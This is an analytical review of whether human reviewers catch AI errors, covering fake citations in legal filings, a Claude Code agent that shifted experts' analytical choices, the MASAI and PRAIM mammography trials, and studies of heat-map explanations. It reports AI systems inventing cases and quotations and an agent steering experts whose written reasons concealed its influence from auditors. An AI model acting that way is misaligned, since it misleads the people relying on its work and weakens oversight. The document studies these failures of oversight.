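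Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, made the same mistake more conspicuously when they answered a complaint about fake cases with a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. A firm cannot assume that a second review will be better than the first if the same person does it in the same way. These examples are extreme, though, and most lawyers probably check more carefully once a court is watching.

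### What the count leaves out

The *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists failures that somebody caught. According to its scope note, Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many AI drafts lawyers reviewed, or how many invented cases they removed before filing.

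The same count could therefore come from very good or very bad reviewers. Suppose that lawyers let through 1,000 drafts with invented cases and courts noticed 800 of them. The lawyers' miss rate would be 1% if they had started with 100,000 such drafts and 50% if they had started with 2,000, but the database would show the same 800 cases. The database also depends on a judge or an opponent looking up the citation, so it probably undercounts subtler errors such as the false quotations in Brinsa's example.

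Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He has some commercial reason to say the opposite, because he also offers an automated reference checker, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). His judgement is plausible given how many filings courts receive, but it is about how common the problem is, not how well lawyers review drafts.

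Scientific papers allow a better count, because researchers can check all the references instead of waiting for complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. If these were all among the audited references, more than one in about 750 references from that year was invented, because the 111 million also cover earlier years. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references. Courts may do better, since an opposing lawyer has a much stronger motive to find a fake case than a peer reviewer has to find a fake reference.

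### The Yale trial

Unlike court records, a randomised trial can compare the finished work with what the model would have produced alone. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and 79% of those who took part had at least three years' experience.

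Merali randomly assigned each participant to use one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and evaluating vendor contracts. Experienced professionals in the same field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, about a third of a standard deviation, and people also worked faster. For the analytical tasks, Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers. On these tasks, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model raised the grade of its own answers by 0.51 points but did not raise the grade of people working with the models.

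| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade (0–7) |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5–6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Merali concludes that participants improved weak drafts and degraded strong ones. The grades are consistent with that, but the trial gave participants access to a chatbot, not a finished draft to review. Someone who asked a strong model for two paragraphs and wrote the rest never had a draft worth a 6 to make worse. The pay may also have mattered, because nobody earned more for a 6 than for a 5, and people who finished sooner earned more per minute.

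The flat line is also less certain than it looks. An even split of 500 people between the 13 models and the control group would put about 36 in each, and only the analytical tasks count towards this result. A p-value of 0.85 means the data show no trend, but a small study can easily miss a modest one. Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which reports an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, did find better finished work with better models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. The results may differ because translators can compare every sentence of a draft with the original, while consultants have nothing similar to check a strategy report against.

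The trial's main limitation as evidence about a safeguard is that it measured quality and speed but not safety. Suppose one report in 50 contains an invented figure that would cost the client a lot of money. A reviewer who removed every such figure but made the writing clumsier could prevent nearly all the harm and still lower the average grade. The grade could also rise because a reviewer polished the prose but left the figure in. Merali's results are good evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve the work, but they do not show how many dangerous errors that person would catch.

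### Experts who adopted the agent's preferences

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a common assumption among professionals that they make the important decisions while an AI agent does the work. Its 50 participants were specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. They used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for farmers and then recommended whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it.

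In Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the analysis involved four choices between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided its preference on the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for its side. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

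Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, a manager who carefully reviews only the final recommendation is reviewing too late, because earlier choices about method have largely determined it.

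These results do not show overreliance, because neither option was wrong, and accepting a well-argued suggestion may even be sensible in that situation. The agent also seems to have made the work much better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses.

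Many reviewers using the same model could all lean the same way and mistake their agreement for confirmation. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, so their justifications would look to an auditor like independent expert reasoning.

The study is small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes. But an effect this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the analysis. The researchers suggest that agents argue both sides or ask for the user's view first. Having users decide first reduced overreliance in earlier research, but participants in this study often abandoned a view they already held, so asking first may not be enough if the agent then argues for the other side.

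### What makes a draft checkable

Mistakes in a draft can take anywhere from a minute to a day to find. In legal work, the quickest check is whether a case exists. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit whose software compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A citator, usually a paid service, shows whether a later court has overturned the decision. Checking whether the case supports the argument requires a careful read, and only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a needless concession.

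For a brief with 30 citations, checking that the cases exist would take half an hour at one minute each, and reading them would take ten hours at 20 minutes each. If the AI system saved six hours of drafting, a lawyer who read every case would lose four hours by using it, and so might be tempted to do only the half-hour check and sign. These times are invented, but some evidence from medicine suggests that checking can use up the time saved. The Transmitter's *From bench to bot* describes two studies in which clinicians who started from AI-drafted replies to patients spent about as long on messages as those who wrote their own, although in one study those using the drafts reported less mental strain.

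Links to sources reduce the effort of reading them, and an assistant connected to a case database doesn't have to guess as often. But legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites in *Handling Hallucinations*. Newer tools may well do better. A working link could also reassure a reviewer who never opens it, much as the real case names in Brinsa's example made the false claims harder to notice.

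If models stop inventing cases but keep making subtler mistakes, automatic checks will therefore catch a shrinking share of the errors. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A client can lose a case because of such a mistake without anyone noticing that AI was involved. Charlotin's count could then fall while the harm to clients stayed the same.

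The best experimental support for making drafts easier to check comes from outside law. Explanations reduced overreliance when answers were easy to check, and Caper's reviewing model wrongly blocked fewer commands when it was given their observed effects. A law firm could run a similar test by planting false citations in drafts and randomly giving some reviewers links, lookup results or more time. The firm would also learn how often its reviewers miss false citations.

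### Whether a signature helps if the signer misses errors

Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, accepts that reviewers may make a strong model's work worse but argues that review can still reduce risk by keeping someone accountable. When a named person signs the work, a court can sanction them and an injured client can pursue a claim against them. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, similarly holds that scientists who delegate research tasks to AI remain responsible for how the work gets done.

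This is a good reason to keep the signature, but holding people accountable afterwards prevents harm only if it makes them check beforehand. The incentive to check may be weak. Suppose that skipping the full check saves a lawyer $3,000 worth of time and that courts catch one bad brief in 100. A $2,500 fine then costs the lawyer an average of $25 per bad brief. Losing a client or a reputation does far more damage, which is probably why most lawyers do check. Raising the chance of detection might prevent more bad briefs than raising the fine, and courts could raise it cheaply by running every filing through a citation lookup.

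Courts have also started to make the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement matters more, because it covers the reading that the lawyer in Brinsa's example skipped. A rule like this is fair to lawyers, who can open the cases and read them. It would be harder to justify holding reviewers responsible for errors they had neither the time nor the information to find.

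## Breast cancer screening: a trial that measured harm

Unlike many errors that lawyers miss, a cancer that radiologists miss is usually found later, because the woman develops symptoms and a hospital records the diagnosis. A Swedish trial could therefore test an AI system together with its human reviewers and count the cancers they missed.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (X-rays of the breast) read with or without AI support. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial, whereas most of the figures on chatbots and coding agents come from the companies that sell those products.

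### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. They can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before clearing the woman or recalling her for further tests. The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer detected. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

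In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, without explaining why it had marked them. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the image before switching on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software could not clear or recall anyone by itself.

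Interim results from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how unevenly the cancers were spread.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists knew the scores and may have searched harder when the score was high, so the table could make the software look more accurate than it is. But Lång and colleagues also cite studies that ran the same version on old mammograms. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10.

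Lång and colleagues expected the scores to bias the radiologists and designed the trial to use this bias. They hoped that low scores would lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women and that high scores would lead them to overlook fewer cancers. The risk is that low scores also make radiologists careless about the few cancers the software has missed.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

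The results for all the women are in two papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

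| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The trial did not time the readings, but at the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving would be about 970 hours.

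The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's top 1% of risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they clearly did not just follow the software. In the interim results, they recalled 189 of 490 of these women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by more than a third. Some of the women they did not recall may also have had cancer, but recall counts cannot show how many.

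### What the interval cancers prove

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused any trouble, and treating them does harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and a screening method that mainly increased it would still have a high detection rate. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screenings, in women who were told that their mammograms were clear. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their number is therefore the trial's closest measure of harm, although not all of them reflect mistakes. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20% to 30% look highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram when researchers review it.

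Interval cancers occurred in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers had set the margin at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% higher rate, so the method passed narrowly.

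A margin like this is a judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable in return for less work, and the question remains open for anyone who would accept only 10% more interval cancers. The result also does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist nonetheless called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, more accurately calls it nonsignificant. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) quotes the trial's own paper as saying that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance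 of confirming it.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest of the extra cancers would either have surfaced more than two years later, often at the next screening, or never. Women whose cancers would have surfaced later gain from earlier treatment, while those whose cancers never would have are overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence for earlier detection. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had spread into the surrounding tissue, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. But 33 of those 53 were of the lowest invasive grade. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next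 round of screening should find fewer in the women who were screened with AI.

The same doubt applies to sensitivity, which the researchers calculated by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection in this calculation, so part of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% could come from finding harmless disease. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

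### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

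| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions making them more accurate.

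Both findings can hold because MASAI measured the net effect of AI, whereas the experiment isolated what happens when the AI is wrong. The net effect depends on how often that is. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced group would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly. If only 3% were wrong and they responded in the same way, they would rate 81% correctly. (They might trust a more reliable system even more, which would make its rare errors harder to catch.)

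The tasks also differed. In the experiment, a rating one step away from the right answer counted as an error, although in practice the woman might still have been recalled. The MASAI radiologists, nearly all of them experienced, read each image before they saw the AI's marks. A second radiologist read the riskiest cases, and a wrong decision could harm a real patient.

Even so, MASAI does not rule out automation bias. Lång and colleagues argued in 2023 that the bias did no damage, because false positives had not increased. But false positives reveal only errors of commission. If a low score made radiologists less careful and they missed a cancer, that error of omission would have appeared among the interval cancers, which the trial had not yet counted.

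Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study that looked for errors of this kind. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used AI. Even with such a drop, AI could increase the total number of cancers found. For example, the software might flag 80 of 100 cancers. If its help raised detection of those 80 from 71% to 90% and cut detection of the other 20 from 71% to 39%, radiologists would find about 80 cancers instead of 71. But they would miss cancers in about six women that they would have caught without AI.

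People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI system or from a human expert. In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and in that part of Sweden the second sees the first one's verdict, so the second could also have followed the first one's mistakes.

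### Routine screening in Germany

MASAI tested one AI system at a single Swedish centre. A much larger German study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use AI. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert if the software rated a mammogram highly suspicious, but only after a radiologist had judged it to be clear.

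With the safety net, radiologists make their first judgement without being influenced by the AI's opinion of the suspicious cases. They saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and eventually found 204 cancers as a result, or about one for every 11 alerts. These made up 12% of all the cancers in the AI group, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, or by 17.6%, with slightly fewer recalls. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4). Some adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI viewer more often for mammograms that the software classified as normal. A check with a placebo in place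 of AI supports the method, since it gave a difference near zero, but it had a wide margin of error. Some of the study's authors also work for Vara.

More than half of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM were non-invasive. Detection of non-invasive cancer rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues do not report data on interval cancers, which would help to show whether overdiagnosis occurred.

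Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% rise in detection. In three trials that either assigned women at random or read the same mammograms both ways, the rise was 13%, with a confidence interval that included a fall. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that confounding would produce this pattern. MASAI's 29% is well above the average for the stronger designs, so another screening programme should not count on a gain that large. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software and the way radiologists use it may explain why two earlier trials found only 4% to 5% more cancers.

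PRAIM's results also bear on whether a person needs to read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. Human review of the normal cases found one cancer per 7,700 women and led to nearly 1,900 false alarms. The researchers estimated that leaving those mammograms unread would have kept almost all of the gain in detection and cut recalls by 15%. Screening services might still want to keep the review, since those 20 women would otherwise have received a clear result, but its benefit is small for the work it takes.

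### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can correct an AI system only if they can do the task well without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI after they had become used to it.

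The study covered 19 doctors at four centres and 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that all of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez is more cautious. The study had no control group, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. The researchers say that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which makes a problem at one hospital an unlikely cause but does not rule out something that affected all of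 them. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. Three months of data is too little to distinguish lost skill from a habit of waiting for the highlight, which might disappear after a few weeks without AI.

Sánchez's search found no other study that measured skill loss directly, but MASAI contains some indirect evidence. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked with and without AI for 20 months. If AI had weakened their unaided reading, the control group's detection rate should have fallen, which would also have made AI look better than it was. The control group's rate was 5.0 per 1,000, and Lång and colleagues give the programme's usual rate as 5 per 1,000, so there is little sign of skill loss. However, these radiologists still read without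 AI in about half of their sessions, and they would lose that practice if a service used AI for every mammogram.

Loss of skill does not necessarily make AI harmful overall. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients would be better off as long as AI was nearly always available. The loss of skill would matter most when the system failed, or when it missed a growth that only an attentive doctor would have caught.

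### Why harm could be counted here

Biopsies showed which of the recalled women had cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry showed later diagnoses among the women the radiologists had cleared. Most operators of other AI systems have outcome data only for the cases that were flagged. Cancer is also common enough to count, and the trial recorded about 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women. If the rate had been 10 in a million, it would have recorded about one.

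The control group was just as important. Nobody knows how many interval cancers are unavoidable, so a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women would be hard to interpret without the control group's rate of 1.76.

Radiologists learned in their routine work whether the women they had recalled had cancer, and this feedback may have improved the trial's result as well as its measurement. AI's advantage in detection rose from 20% in the interim results to 29% at the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning how to use the system and when to trust it. They were well qualified to learn this, since 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and only those with more than two years could read alone. General training in AI may not replace this kind of expertise. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still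 reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice.

Measuring harm also took nearly five years. The software began reading mammograms in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. A newer version has since come out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared the two versions on old mammograms. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. It was therefore better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss. The MASAI researchers plan to store their mammograms so that they can test later versions on them. Such tests can show how new software scores each image, but not how a radiologist who sees the new score would decide.

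## Explanations shown to doctors and other decision-makers

The software in the Swedish screening trial marked suspicious areas on a mammogram without explaining why. Many developers and regulators expect explanations to help reviewers notice when a model is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving some reviewers the explanation and others only the model's answer.

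### How software produces an explanation

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way to share a joint profit among partners. Each input counts as a partner, and its share is how much the prediction changes when that input is added. This change depends on which inputs were added before it, so the method averages the change over every possible order.

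Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two facts, whether the patient has a fever and whether the X-ray shows a shadow.

| Inputs given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Fever only | 30% |
| Shadow only | 50% |
| Both | 80% |

The fever adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The shadow adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 40. Together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 80%. For $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

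$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the prediction from the inputs in $S$ alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so software often estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly.

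Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other patients, and the result can depend on which patients it uses. The resulting breakdown describes the model's calculation, not the patient's illness. It would look just as clear if the model gave fever far too much weight.

Heat maps for medical images often come from a method called Grad-CAM. The later layers of an image model contain many small grids of numbers, each of which responds to some pattern at each place in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the model's score would change if the numbers in a grid rose slightly, which gives that grid a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

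$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The score is $y$, the number in grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is $A^k_{ij}$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a spot where they contain 4 and 1 gets a brightness of 1.8. A spot where they contain 1 and 4 gets −0.3, so it stays blank. The finished map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a bright patch over the lung could mean that the model responded to an infection, to fluid or to a tube lying on the patient's chest.

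A language model's written reason is more text generated by the same model. Reasoning models write before they answer, so the text can influence the answer, while other models may answer first and give a reason when asked. In both cases, the text may not match the computation that produced the answer, because nothing forces it to.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a bad model. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

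In the study Miliard describes in *JAMA research*, participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model was far more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was over 80, and another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the older patients. GI & Hepatology News gives the changes in accuracy from the baseline of 73%, here in percentage points:

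| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt performance far more than the standard model helped. Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the changes from the baseline. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable because it is based on random assignment.

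Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told GI & Hepatology News that the team had expected participants to notice the misplaced highlights and stop relying on the model. But to do that, a clinician has to see that the bright area is outside the lungs, infer that the model used something irrelevant and set its prediction aside. The clinician then still has to make the diagnosis, which is as much work as it would have been without AI.

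A heat map that highlights the wrong area doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. An 85-year-old may well have pneumonia even if the model predicted it from their bones. The heat maps appeared only when the model's score was at least 50 out of 100, so they offered no help with a disease that the model had scored too low.

The experiment was an online survey, so it measured diagnostic accuracy, not harm to patients. Its participants were also younger than average. Each saw only three biased cases, and clinicians who used one model for months might notice that it kept finding pneumonia in old people. On the other hand, the bias was unusually crude, and a subtler one would be harder to see in a heat map.

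### Clinicians like heat maps more than they benefit from them

Other studies of medical images mostly agree with the *JAMA* result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, though greater trust helps only when the model is right. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had got wrong. Two of those found a benefit and two found harm.

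In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that participants changed because of the explanations got worse. In another study, 45 emergency doctors used a model with heat maps while reading real patients' chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses in response to it, so the heat maps could neither help nor harm.

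An experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions tested overreliance more directly. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced agreement with incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, and real software may produce worse ones, which makes the result more discouraging.

Eye-tracking offers a possible reason. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and decided on fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. An AI system gave them safe advice in some cases and unsafe advice in others. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Explanations will do little to reveal unexpected mistakes if people study them only when they suspect something is wrong.

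Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would have led the model to a different diagnosis. In one study with 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, with 10 clinicians, presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy. In the largest study of this kind, 118 people who were not medical experts rated altered images above heat maps for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But these ratings do not show that the participants would have caught more errors.

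### Explained AI compared with no AI, and with unexplained AI

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers. One analysis compared people who had an AI prediction and an explanation with people who had no AI. The other compared the group given explanations with people who had the prediction alone, and only this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

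*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared the combination with people alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. An organisation deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs the second comparison.

The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the first group's average score was half a standard deviation higher than the second group's.

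| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with explained AI and people without AI | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | Haag |
| People with explained AI and people with unexplained AI | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | Haag |
| People with AI and people without AI | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| People with AI and the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues |

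Haag's first result, based on 4,589 participants, is a respectable gain. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained AI did better than about 70% of people without AI. Nearly all of that gain probably comes from the prediction, so a vendor would be wrong to quote it as proof that explanations work. In the second comparison, based on 7,706 participants, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those without one, where 50% would mean no difference.

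Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, where it could have been due to chance. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the pooled effect to 0.07 and made it statistically insignificant. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, had already found an effect of 0.09, but the newer analysis, whose estimate was no larger, was more precise because it covered about twice as many papers. Haag had too few for the effect to be statistically significant.

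Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, which fits poorly with the medical review's optimistic conclusions about examples. Both findings may be right for the studies they cover, since many of Haag's were not medical, but the pooled result is a reason to wait for larger trials before replacing heat maps with examples.

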